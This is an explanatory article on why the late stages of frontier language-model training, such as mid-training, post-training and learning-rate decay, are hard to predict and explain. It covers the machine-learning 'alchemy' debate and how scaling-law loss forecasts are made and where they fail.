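# Why the late stages of AI model training are hard to predict and their gains hard to explain

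## How is a frontier model trained, and what counts as the late stage?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Developers train frontier models, the most capable of their day, in stages: a very long first stage on many kinds of text, a shorter one on selected text, and then training on tasks, worked examples and judgements about what makes a good answer. Much of what users notice appears only towards the end. Developers can predict some of these late changes quite well, but others surprise them and may stay unexplained after the model is on sale.

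### What happens in a training run

A model consists mostly of weights. These are numbers, about a trillion of them in the case below, which the program combines with its input by fixed arithmetic to produce an output. The weights start out random and training adjusts them. Text goes in as tokens, often words or parts of words, and at each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Loss measures how far off these predictions are. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really followed:

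loss = −(1/T) Σ log p(token *t* | all earlier tokens)

T is the number of tokens. With natural logarithms, a model that gives equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 200,000 has a loss of about 12.2. A loss of 1 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens is about 37%.

Training lowers the loss in gradient steps. In each step, the software takes a batch of text, calculates how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed a little (the gradient), and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the shift. In the simplest version, the new weight is the old weight minus the learning rate times the gradient. Methods used in practice also rescale the gradient by its recent history.

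The system periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights that engineers can use to restart the run or test the model at that point. A seed is the number that fixes the run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. The same recipe with a different seed gives different weights and somewhat different scores. Compute is the total amount of arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations.

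A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. AIME, for instance, is an American mathematics competition for school students, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of programming problems in real software projects. Developers use benchmark scores to guide a model's development as well as to advertise it. RLHF Book's *Lecture 12*, part of an online course on post-training, says that every training decision is based on these scores, including which checkpoint to release.

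### Pre-training: 30 trillion tokens

*MAI-Thinking-1*, a June 2026 technical report from Microsoft AI, describes a complete training pipeline, including token counts, learning rates and often the reasons for a choice. The company does not claim that the model leads the field. The model has about a trillion weights but uses only 35 billion for each token, because the network contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and sends each token through 8 of 512.

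Pre-training used 30 trillion tokens. Code made up 55% of them, science and mathematics 21%, and general web text 15%; the rest came from books, other documents and text in languages other than English. Each gradient step used 134 million tokens, so the stage took roughly 224,000 steps. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active weight per token, the stage required about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Microsoft AI ran it on 8,192 Nvidia GB200 chips, and its figures for lost time imply a run of about three weeks. The loss spiked several times early on and recovered without intervention. In the logs, the spikes mostly affected code and coincided with too many tokens being routed to a few experts.

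The pre-trained model can continue almost any kind of text and has absorbed a great deal of knowledge. It does not reliably answer questions, follow instructions or work through long problems, because nothing in its training singled out those responses from other ways of continuing a text. It can also fail a test for trivial reasons. One mathematics benchmark gives credit only for answers typeset in a particular kind of box, so a model that has not learned the convention gets no credit even when its answers are correct. For this reason, Microsoft AI judged its pre-training experiments by loss on nearly 40 collections of text held out of the training data.

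Rival models at this point look much alike by that kind of measure. On held-out mathematical text, the company's model scored 0.384 bits per byte, compared with 0.385 for Kimi K2, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and 0.379 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Bits per byte is a form of loss, so lower is better, and it allows comparison between models with different vocabularies.

### Mid-training: 3.4 trillion tokens, then 150 billion

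In mid-training, the model still learns to predict the next token, but the data and training settings change. Microsoft AI drew only on its pre-training collection, which it filtered for quality and mixed in different proportions. Science and mathematics rose to 35%, code stayed at 55%, and everything else fell to 10%. Microsoft AI also used longer sequences of text and a learning rate far below the pre-training peak.

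| Phase | Amount of training | Longest sequence (tokens) | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 30 trillion tokens | 16,384 | up to 2 × 10⁻⁴, then down to 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Mid-training, phase 1 | 3.4 trillion tokens | 65,536 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ down to 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Mid-training, phase 2 | 150 billion tokens | 262,144 | constant 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Reinforcement learning | thousands of steps | about 128,000 per response | about 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

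In Microsoft AI's trials, mainly on smaller models, accuracy at finding facts in a long input collapsed once the input went well beyond the lengths seen in training. After a short phase of training on long sequences, accuracy stayed near perfect up to 256,000 tokens, which *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* equates to a 600-page document. Most of the fall in loss on long inputs came within the first 1 to 10% of that phase. Microsoft AI infers that the model already had the necessary abilities and was only adjusting to unfamiliar positions in the text. That is plausible, but the speed of the change is only indirect evidence for it.

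After mid-training, the base model is therefore better prepared for mathematics and code and can use much longer inputs. It still has no settled way of behaving and no practice in deciding how long to work on a problem before answering.

### Post-training: three specialists and a merger

In reinforcement learning, a post-training method, the model attempts a task and a program or a second model scores the attempt. Training then makes higher-scoring attempts more likely. Microsoft AI started from a base model that had not been trained on worked-out chains of reasoning. It then trained three specialist models separately: one for science, mathematics and competitive programming; one for software engineering and tool use; and one for helpfulness and safety.

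A 2024 AIME problem that asks for the sum of three values of a number *k* shows what changed along the way. A weaker version of the model guessed 40, 152 and 512 based on numbers visible in the question, and answered 704. A stronger version derived four candidates (8, 32, 200 and 512), checked each against the condition that the solutions be positive, rejected 512 and gave the correct answer, 240. In software tasks, the stronger versions began running unit tests on their own fixes, whereas weaker ones had read over the changes and declared the job done. These are selected excerpts, so they don't show how common the change was.

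To combine the specialists, the company then collected responses from all three and trained a single model to reproduce them, a procedure known as supervised fine-tuning. It did not average their weights. Helpfulness and safety supplied 33% of the examples but only 2% of the tokens, because the mathematical and coding responses were much longer. This imbalance did no apparent harm. A final, light round of reinforcement learning targeted safety, needless refusals and style. Even this round slowly worsened reasoning on hard tasks unless the team kept some mathematics and code in the training mixture.

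The finished model writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. It scored 97.0% on AIME 2025 and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro. In blind comparisons on 1,276 everyday tasks, human raters preferred it to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 49% of cases and preferred Sonnet in 45%; they preferred the larger Claude Opus 4.6 to it by 52% to 43%. It remained weak at computer terminal tasks, scoring 46.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 against 59.1% for Sonnet 4.6. Microsoft AI had not trained it on terminal-based tasks.

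Much of what users notice is less tangible than these scores. *LLM Training Demystified* (2026), a developer's guide, attributes an assistant's style, refusals, instruction following, tool use and general smoothness to post-training. Microsoft's style guide for the model covers details such as using emojis sparingly and avoiding flattering introductions.

### What "late" covers

Here, the late stage means learning-rate decay, mid-training and post-training. The boundaries are not always clear. Some developers hold the learning rate constant for most of pre-training and lower it in a final phase, often introducing their best data at the same time, as *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) describes. Microsoft's schedule instead lowered the rate smoothly from soon after the start, so only the last part of the decay counts as late.

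Mid-training has no standard definition either. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pre-training and post-training that mixes specialised data with general data, and is typically shorter than pre-training and longer than fine-tuning. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a series of phases resembling learning-rate decay, in which developers also refine the data and lengthen the input. Under the second definition, mid-training and decay overlap. They often overlap in practice too, which makes their effects hard to separate.

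The late stages of training can be large. Microsoft's two mid-training phases used 3.55 trillion tokens, over a tenth of the total for pre-training and mid-training combined, and its largest reinforcement-learning job used 4,864 chips, most of them to generate attempts. According to Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, a laboratory can add improvements to only a few large pre-training runs a year, but it can improve post-training more or less continuously.

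Each stage starts from the weights that the previous one left behind. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes the whole process as a nested function:

final model = post(mid(pre(random weights)))

The aim is then to choose all three stages together so that the final model does best at its tasks. The early choice that produces the best base model may not produce the best finished model, and the paper's title reports such a case. In principle, a developer could train a model to completion with every candidate recipe and compare the results. Microsoft AI considered doing this for its data mixtures but found it prohibitively expensive, so it chose between them by loss.

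### Three questions about a late improvement

A model can thus look ordinary for most of its training and much better near the end. Broadly, it improves because the developers give it better data, longer inputs and a great deal of practice. But they may be unable to explain more specific changes, such as why one version began to check its own answers, or why this month's model writes better code than last month's. IBM's *What does AI look like?* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work".

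Remarks like his mix three questions that are better kept separate. The forecasting question is whether a developer could have known the result before paying for the run. The mechanism question is what changed inside the model and why that change produced the new behaviour. The attribution question is which of the hundreds of decisions that went into the model caused the gain. A good answer to one of these questions can leave the others unanswered.

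Forecasts can succeed without a known mechanism. Microsoft AI trained a ladder of models of increasing size and fitted their losses to the curve L = A·C^(−α) + E, where C is compute, E is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and A and α come from the fit. The team can use the curve to predict the loss of a larger run and to judge proposed changes, but it doesn't explain why loss should follow such a law. Based on results from the ladder, the team adopted an unusually high rate of dropout, which sets a random share of the network's internal values to zero during training. The team describes the effect as regularisation, meaning a restraint on fitting the training data too closely, but that term names the effect more than it explains it.

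Developers can also trace a gain to a particular decision without knowing why it helped. The company ended pre-training with the learning rate at a tenth of its peak, rather than the more common hundredth, because "decaying the LR less improved post-RL results". The effect showed up a whole stage later, after reinforcement learning (RL), and the team doesn't explain what caused it.

Occasionally a mechanism is fairly clear. The attention layers are the parts of the network that let a token draw on earlier ones. The team found that with random initial weights, these layers averaged over the preceding text, so the next layer received similar inputs for different tokens and sent too many of them to the same experts. Engineers can measure each of these steps. Setting the attention output to zero at the start of training greatly reduced the initial crowding and made training more efficient.

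It is much harder to explain a gain when several changes are made at once. Efficiency rose by 40% between the second and third versions of Microsoft's design, meaning the older design would have needed 1.4 times the compute to reach the same loss. The company lists one architectural change between the two, a new way of sending tokens to experts. But it says the list includes only changes that mattered for its computing infrastructure, and that other changes contributed to the gain. The published figures do not show how much of the 40% came from the new routing.

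## What do practitioners mean when they call training alchemy?

Machine-learning researchers have argued over the word "alchemy" since December 2017, when Ali Rahimi of Google told an audience at NIPS, one of the field's main conferences, that "Machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He and Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, had won an award there for an older paper. Large language models did not exist yet, but the people who train them now use the word too, with several different meanings.

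### The speech and the reply

Rahimi and Recht complained that practical success had outpaced understanding. One of their examples was batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using averages over the current batch of data. It worked very well, but nobody could explain why. Other examples concerned gradient descent, or training by gradient steps. It failed to settle at a minimum on a small two-layer network. In two problems that users of Google's TensorFlow software had reported, changing the order in which the computer added up numbers led to very different solutions.

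A week later, the pair corrected some of this in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017). One supposed failure of gradient descent was a software bug, in which a change in rounding had turned a setting of 0.999 into 1 and caused divisions by zero. A colleague also thought the two-layer example was suspiciously extreme, so the pair reran it on a much milder version of the problem and got similar behaviour.

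They explained that they had used "alchemy" to name a way of working that produces practical results, not as an insult. By "rigor" they meant replacing "trying things until they work" with controlled experiments of the kind physicists run, not proving more theorems. They also offered a reason why the puzzles persist. Practitioners adjust a network's design until gradient descent can train it, so the designs that survive are those that suit gradient descent. A better optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) may then fit the training data faster but produce a network that does worse on new data. If that is right, nobody can fully explain the network or the optimiser separately.

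Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who was then at Facebook, called the charge of alchemy insulting and, more importantly, wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He argued that working devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope preceded optics and the steam engine preceded thermodynamics. Theorists prefer simple phenomena, he wrote, and take up complicated ones only once they have practical importance. He also thought the attitude behind the charge was dangerous, because researchers had once abandoned neural networks for over ten years, despite good results, for lack of mathematical guarantees. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light while knowing they were dropped somewhere else. He said that anyone unhappy with the state of the theory should work on it.

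In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi accepted much of this. He wrote that alchemical approaches speed up the field, and he admired people who could build a system on intuition. He thought the problem was teaching, because researchers talked about entire models instead of small building blocks, and newcomers saw only magic. He wanted "simple experiments and simple theorems" that would let others reach the same level.

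LeCun's history is a good answer to someone who wants theory first, but Rahimi did not want that. The telescope shows that a device can work before anyone explains it, but has no bearing on whether its builders should test one part at a time. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* also argues, in defence of the street light, that someone who wants to understand the terrain, rather than find the keys, does well to start where it is easiest to see. LeCun kept to his position. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Perhaps AI Is Modern Alchemy. And That’s Not a Bad Thing* describes a later talk in which he classed deep learning as an engineering science, the science of inventing new artefacts, and said that Rahimi had confused this with alchemy.

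Rahimi's next contribution was a more practical paper, which he and three co-authors presented at a conference in Vancouver in April 2018. *Winner's Curse?* (Sculley, Snoek and colleagues, 2018) examined the relation between the field's pace and its empirical rigour. It documented cases of the problem and proposed remedies, according to *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?* (Hutson, 2018), an article in *Science*. MindBlog (2018) quotes the article on two of Rahimi's suggestions. One is the ablation study, in which researchers delete parts of an algorithm one at a time to see what each part does. The other is "sliced analysis", which breaks a result down to find out whether gains in some areas came with losses elsewhere that an average score can hide.

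At least one large developer, Microsoft AI, has since made testing official policy. One of its design principles is that "every decision must be testable", through ablations and other methods. One small part of the company's model has done well in such tests for years but still lacks a full explanation.

### "Divine benevolence"

Nearly all large language models are Transformers, a network design in which attention layers alternate with feed-forward layers. A feed-forward layer processes the list of numbers *x* that represents a single token. The original version multiplies *x* by a matrix of weights *W*, replaces negative results with zero (an operation called ReLU), and multiplies by a second matrix *W*₂. A gated version called SwiGLU computes two products from *x* and multiplies them together, element by element:

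original: max(0, *xW*) *W*₂

SwiGLU: (Swish(*xW*) ⊗ *xV*) *W*₂, where Swish(*z*) = *z* / (1 + e^(−*z*))

In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Noam Shazeer, then at Google, compared the two designs using the same amount of computation. He cut the width of the gated layer by a third to make up for the extra matrix *V*. After 524,288 training steps, the loss on held-out text was 1.677 for the original and 1.636 for SwiGLU. He also trained each design four times for a shorter period. The gap in those runs was 0.053, while repeat runs of the same design varied by at most 0.010, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Swish without the gate brought no improvement. A gate without Swish or ReLU lowered the loss to 1.648, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from the multiplication.

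Shazeer ran a respectable set of ablations, then wrote that he had no explanation for the result: "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence." The wording was a joke, as was an earlier footnote that justifies leaving out the layer's bias terms "in the interest of ML fairness", but the admission was accurate.

The result has held up. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) re-tested many proposed changes and found that a close relative of SwiGLU lowered the final loss from 1.865 to 1.807, while Swish alone again made no difference. Microsoft AI used SwiGLU in every feed-forward layer of its June 2026 model, but Nvidia's Nemotron-3 design uses the square of ReLU instead. The August 2026 experiments in *Training nGPT* (2026) compared the two in models of up to 30 billion weights. SwiGLU's lead grew with scale, reaching 1% of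 the training loss. It ran up to 5% slower, but its net advantage was still 15–20%.

*The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation. It analyses two-layer networks under a standard simplification in which a fixed matrix determines how training proceeds. Each entry of the matrix measures how strongly a training step on one example affects the output for another. The number of steps needed to reach a given error grows roughly in proportion to the matrix's condition number, which is the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue. For *n* training examples with *d* input values each, the condition number scales as *n*/*d* without a gate and as *n*/*d*² with one, so the gated network should learn faster.

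In experiments on larger networks, including the language model GPT-2, gating did little to narrow the gap between the loss on training data and on new data, which fits the idea that gating mostly speeds up training. This answer is partial because the proof assumes random inputs, a simpler gate than SwiGLU, and a smaller network than Microsoft's 78-layer model. Six years after the joke, Lyu and colleagues describe the reasons for the advantage as unclear.

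### Four meanings of the word

SwiGLU is alchemy in the sense that it works but nobody can fully explain why. Windows on Theory takes a similar meaning from the speech, that alchemy refers to tricks that do well in practice but are poorly understood. The term doesn't imply carelessness here, because researchers can attribute the gain to SwiGLU even though they can't fully explain what causes it.

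Others use "alchemy" to mean skill that practitioners cannot write down. Rahimi suggested that LeCun was so good at building deep models because he had run more experiments than almost anyone. Someone with that experience may make good choices without being able to give reasons that a colleague could check. Outsiders can judge such a person only by results, and frontier training produces few of them because large runs are so expensive.

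A harsher meaning is copying. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, complained in the *Science* article that people "gravitate around cargo-cult practices", imitating the outward form of something successful without knowing which part matters. He gave the example that researchers have pet methods for tuning the learning rate and don't know why one is better than another. Often a team that inherits a setting just hasn't tested it against alternatives, which would show whether it helps, even with no theory of why.

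People sometimes call a field alchemy because its results do not reproduce. Hutson treats this as a separate problem, which arises when researchers experiment and publish in inconsistent ways. He also separates alchemy from the "black box" problem of explaining how a particular AI reached its conclusion. He seems right to separate alchemy from poor reproducibility, because SwiGLU reproduces well but remains unexplained, and a result that fails to reproduce may have a simple explanation, such as a lucky seed. The TensorFlow examples fall in between, because a change that should have made no difference led training to a different solution.

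### How laboratory staff talk now

*Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training* (2025) recounts an April 2025 video conversation about the model's pre-training between OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and three of the company's technical staff, Alex Paino, Amin Tootoonchian and Daniel Selsam. The defining feature of the GPT line was said to be that developers can predict the loss and that a lower loss brings "greater intelligence in all these intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". The team credited a small further fall in loss with giving the model more common sense and a better grasp of nuance and context.

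This is alchemy in the first sense above, but only for half of the process. The staff could forecast a number, but they couldn't explain as well how that number turns into the qualities users notice. They were also talking about their own product, and "intelligence" is a generous word for what GPT-4.5 added. *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* notes that Altman warned at its release that it "won't crush benchmarks". OpenAI's technical paper stated that GPT-4.5 "is not a frontier model", a line that the company deleted hours later without explanation, according to Fortune (2025). GPT-4.5's price was 15 to 30 times that of its predecessor, GPT-4o.

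Nathan Lambert, who trains language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, finds the episode puzzling. In his talk *Crafting a good (reasoning) model* (Interconnects, 2025), he recalled Altman saying that GPT-4.5 had used ten times the compute of GPT-4. Lambert called the improvement in evaluations a minor tick up, yet people liked the model, especially its humour, and he still used it regularly. His explanation is that a model has to get three things right at once: benchmark scores, price, and a general feel that nobody has managed to measure.

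Lambert sees that feel as a matter of craft in post-training. It takes "a qualitative eye, deep intuition, and bold stances", and also restraint, since a team lead may have to reject a complex method that raises the scores but makes the model worse to use. His examples of failure are mundane. OpenThinker, an open reasoning model, spent minutes reasoning when a user said hello. Magistral, the first reasoning model from the French company Mistral, formatted every reply like the answer to a mathematics problem. Lambert admits that a vocal critic had picked out these cases, and he praises the training methods behind both models. Fixing such problems takes extra rounds of fine-tuning at the end, when competitors' releases put pressure on the company to ship.

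This is the unwritten skill that Rahimi wanted experts to teach, though Lambert explains more of it than the word "art" suggests. He traces several oddities to particular rewards or training data, and anyone could test those explanations. He also thinks luck may play a part, and speaks of a company getting "a really lucky model". In his view, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got all three things right and felt ahead of its time, but such jumps are rare. He was judging Claude as a user, without inside knowledge of how Anthropic made it.

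### Late success and late disappointment

Few people with direct knowledge have described, under their own names, how a model improved or failed late in training. The GPT-4.5 conversation comes closest. Early in the run, training was so slow that the projected finish was about two years away. After the engineers fixed a few problems, training sped up considerably and the team's mood changed. Staff also said that runs that looked bad turned out to be fine about half the time. These details are useful, but because the improvement they describe was in training speed, we learn little from them about when the model became good.

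The best-known disappointment is Behemoth, the largest of Meta's Llama 4 models, though the account comes almost entirely from unnamed sources. Capital Brief's *Meta delays latest AI model, Behemoth, says WSJ*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Meta had planned internally to release it in April 2025. The date moved to June and then, according to Nusca's *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (2025), to the autumn or later. Engineers were struggling to improve the model substantially, and staff doubted that it was enough of an advance over earlier versions to justify a release. Meta did not comment, and it had never publicly committed to a date.

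In July the *New York Times* reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because of "poor internal performance", according to Analytics India Magazine. By August, according to another *Times* report summarised in Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Plans To Shake Up Meta's AI Efforts, Again* (2025), the team under Meta's new chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, had abandoned Behemoth and started a new model from scratch.

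The sequence suggests that the company learned the model was not good enough only after spending most of the money. The *Journal*'s sources blamed "training challenges", a vague phrase. Pre-training may have produced a weak base model, or post-training may have failed to draw out the abilities of a good one. Behemoth may also have performed much as Meta's engineers had forecast, while rivals raised the standard.

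## What can developers forecast before a run ends?

Developers are best at forecasting the final loss of a pre-training run. They train a series of small models with the recipe they intend to use, fit a curve to the results, and use it to predict the loss of a run hundreds of times larger. In one well-documented case from 2026, the forecast was within 0.2% of the result. Even with a forecast like that, Meta might not have foreseen its trouble with Behemoth, since a model can reach its predicted loss and still disappoint in use.

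### The scaling law, term by term

The usual curve is the one that Microsoft AI fitted to its ladder of models:

L = A·C^(−α) + E

L is the final loss, C is the compute, and E is the irreducible loss. Some of E exists because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can be sure what follows "My name is", so even a perfect predictor would have a loss above zero. The other term, A·C^(−α), is the reducible loss. A sets its overall size, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. Developers know C and L for each small run, and they use a fitting program to search for the A, α and E that bring the curve closest to those points.

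If α is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. Halving the reducible loss would take 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much. On logarithmic axes, reducible loss against compute is a straight line. Extending a straight line is much safer than extending an arbitrary curve, although a wrong estimate of E makes the line bend.

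Laws of this kind became standard after Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* in 2020. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind worked out how to divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more text. They found that model size and the amount of text should grow at roughly the same rate, with about 20 tokens per weight. Their formula, known as the Chinchilla law after the model they trained, has one term for the number of weights and another for the number of tokens. *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that replications of the 20-token ratio gave similar results. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had forecast the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Outsiders could not check this because the company did not disclose the model's size or training compute.

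Practice has since changed. Microsoft AI estimates that 100 to 200 tokens per active weight is the most compute-efficient ratio for its design, but it trains its main models on 500 to 1,000 because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Researchers also keep adjusting the formula. *Skaling* (2026) combines Chinchilla's exponents with Kaplan's way of linking model size and data. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), which covers training with limited data, tested its formula on runs larger than those used to fit it. The formula had the lowest error in 16 of 18 comparisons, and in those 16 the next-best formula's error was typically 1.5 times as large. Some tests used very small problems, such as recognising handwritten digits. Other recent formulas account for the learning-rate schedule.

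### What a small fall in loss is worth

Developers use the same curve to judge a proposed change to the recipe. Microsoft AI calls its measure the efficiency gain. It is the compute that the old recipe would need to reach the new recipe's loss, divided by the compute that the new recipe used:

efficiency gain = f⁻¹(L′) / C′

Here f is the old recipe's fitted curve, and the new recipe reached a loss of L′ with compute C′. The inverse, f⁻¹, gives the compute the old recipe would need to reach a given loss.

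A made-up example shows how sensitive this measure is. Suppose α is 0.05, E is 1.50, and with the same compute the old recipe reaches a loss of 2.00 and the new one 1.99. The new recipe's reducible loss is then 0.49 instead of 0.50, or 2% lower. Since reducible loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), the compute needed is proportional to the reducible loss to the power −20. To match the new recipe, the old one would therefore need (0.50/0.49)^20 times as much compute, or about 1.5 times. On a three-week run like Microsoft AI's, it would need another week and a half to make up a difference of 0.01 in the loss. This is why developers look for differences in the second or third decimal place, including those that appear only late in a run.

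Noise matters just as much. In Shazeer's comparison of feed-forward layers, repeat runs of an unchanged design differed in loss by up to 0.010, although those were short runs. A team comparing single runs this noisy could conclude that a useless change gave a 50% gain. If the curve were steeper, with α at 0.10, the same fall in loss would be a gain of only about 20%.

The result also depends on whether developers count floating-point operations or training time. Microsoft AI tested a design with experts in every layer instead of every second layer. One version had a gain of 1.03 measured by floating-point operations but only 0.82 measured by training time, because the hardware ran it less efficiently. The company kept its existing layout.

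### Forecasts on record before the run

A researcher who tests formulas on finished runs can unintentionally choose the one that fits the known result. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* (2026), the page for one of this open project's models, describes a stricter test, in which the Marin team recorded its forecast in advance. The team fitted a formula to 81 runs from its Delphi family of models, each using between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ operations. The largest Delphi run, with 25 billion weights and 600 billion tokens, used 10²³ operations, over 300 times as many as the biggest run in the fit. Its final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast.

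*Meta Models* (2026) compared several ways of making such a forecast on all seven large Delphi runs. The team's own forecast missed by 0.018 on average. A plain Chinchilla fit to the small runs missed by 0.149, about eight times as much. The most accurate method started from the Chinchilla law and used a general-purpose prediction program to correct its errors based on each run's settings. It missed by 0.009 on average, but by 0.032 on the largest run, and it had the benefit of hindsight. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the formula as well as on the small runs. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) examines the related problem that different laws can fit the same runs almost equally well.

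An error of 0.2% on a loss of 2.00 is 0.004. On the made-up curve above, lowering the loss by that much takes about 17% more compute. Developers can use a forecast this accurate to tell whether a large run is on course, but not whether a late change equivalent to 10% more compute has worked.

Marin later repeated the exercise with a mixture-of-experts model of 129 billion weights, 16 billion of them active. The team forecast a loss of 2.252, and the actual loss was lower, according to Liang's *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026). A lower loss is a better training result, but the difference still counts as forecast error.

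The frontier companies reveal less. In *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen* (Kantrowitz, 2025), an interview from the day of GPT-4.5's release, Chen said that OpenAI makes projections from all its earlier models and that GPT-4.5 had matched them. He gave no loss figures and had an interest in promoting the model. Outside language modeling, *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to particle-physics models and forecast the loss of five others that used up to 113 times as much compute, with a maximum error of 0.66%.

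### The path as well as the end point

A scaling law of this kind predicts only where a run will finish. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, showed that the path there is predictable as well. They trained Transformers of about 10 to 80 million weights to predict chess moves or small images. The larger models trained for longer and reached lower losses, so the raw curves looked different. The researchers then rescaled each one:

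ℓ(x) = (L(x) − E) / (L(1) − E)

Here x is the fraction of the run completed, and ℓ is the reducible loss at that point divided by its final value. After rescaling, the curves for all model sizes lay almost exactly on top of one another, an effect called collapse.

A short calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose that a model with N weights, after training on D tokens, has a loss of

L = E + D^(−μ) + N^(−ν)

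in units that make the constant multipliers equal to 1. Compute is proportional to N × D. For a fixed amount of it, the loss is lowest when μ·D^(−μ) = ν·N^(−ν). The data term is then always r = ν/μ times the size term, whatever the size of the model. For a run that is only partly complete, replace D with xD and divide the reducible loss by its final value. N cancels out:

ℓ(x) = (r·x^(−μ) + 1) / (r + 1)

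What remains depends on the fraction of the run completed, not on model size. This derivation assumes a constant learning rate, but the curves matched even more closely when the learning rate fell towards zero. For much of the run, models of different sizes then differed less than repeat runs of one model with different seeds. This is possible because Qiu and colleagues divided each curve by its own final value. A run that is slightly worse by chance near the end usually finishes slightly worse too, so the division cancels most of the chance variation.

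The match fails when the training settings don't suit the model's size. In a simpler type of network, using the same learning rate for every width broke the match, even at sizes where the final losses were almost identical.

Those models were tiny by current standards. Bergsma and colleagues, at the chip company Cerebras, found collapse in language models of 300 million to 3.9 billion weights, but only when the models shared the same learning-rate schedule, the same number of tokens per weight, and an optimiser that averaged its updates over the same fraction of the run. That fraction depends on the batch size, the learning rate and the weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero. Meta's Llama 2 models differed in their token ratios and averaging periods, and their curves do not line up.

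### Catching a fault during the run

Engineers who know the expected loss curve in advance can see when a run departs from it. Because the final loss isn't known during a run, Bergsma and colleagues scaled the unfinished curve to match a smaller model's between 25% and 50% of training. When they trained a model with 1.8 billion weights, the loss rose visibly only after 90% of training. Comparison with a 500-million-weight model showed that the loss had begun to drift from the expected curve at about 60%, when the job restarted on a new allocation of computing time.

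Because of when the drift appeared, the team did not need to search for repeated data near the end of the run. By trying different batch sizes, they traced the drift to a numerical fault in the code that calculates the loss. The fault occurred only when the hardware processed certain numbers of examples at once. After they corrected the code and restarted from a point before the drift, the loss closely followed the expected curve.

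A run can depart from the curve without a fault. When the team used 234 tokens per weight, the larger models also departed from it late in training, because their loss on the training data fell more than expected. Their loss on held-out text stayed as expected.

Knowing the shape also lets developers choose settings with less computation. The team compared values for weight decay by starting a run with each and predicting its final loss from the part completed. They could make a nearly optimal choice after 30% of training for a model with 1.7 billion weights, and after 10% for one with 3.3 billion. Choosing the run with the lowest loss at that point did not work reliably for the smaller model.

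### Where the forecasts stop

Predicting a failure is harder than catching one that has started. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models and a range of conventional forecasting methods on 682 real training runs, giving them the first 20% of each run and having them predict the rest. The language models were also given each run's settings, description and code. A score of 0 meant no improvement on repeating the last known value, and 1 meant a perfect forecast. On loss curves, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66 and the best curve-fitting method 0.62. On reward curves from reinforcement learning, which are much noisier, the best language model scored 0.43 and the best curve-fitting method 0.13. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail.

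Giving the language models examples of related runs cut their error in forecasting loss curves by 39%. This suggests that forecasting well depends heavily on having seen a similar recipe. The Delphi law, for example, covers a single recipe and data mixture, with model size and data balanced to use compute most efficiently. Even a familiar recipe can behave differently at a new size. When Marin scaled up the recipe for its 8-billion-weight model to 32 billion, most of it carried over, but the loss became unstable between about 70,000 and 80,000 steps. Small experiments can also overstate the benefit of a change, which often shrinks as compute grows.

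A model may also match its forecast only because engineers intervened during the run. Chen told Kantrowitz that OpenAI often stops its large runs, works out what is going on and restarts them.

Changing the data is a more basic problem. Some kinds of text are easier to predict than others, so a new mixture changes E and may change the rest of the curve, and the old fit no longer applies. Because mid-training changes the mixture on purpose, *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* fits a new curve to the early part of each mid-training run and uses it to predict the final loss on mathematical text.

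Finally, an average loss can hide differences between subjects. Microsoft AI's overall measure gives code half the weight and languages other than English a twentieth. The design with experts in every layer had an overall gain of 1.03 in operations, but its gain was 1.06 in mathematics and 0.99 in general knowledge. A good forecast of loss is also not enough to predict benchmark scores. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) found that for the largest Delphi models, even small errors in predicted loss led to large errors in predicted accuracy.

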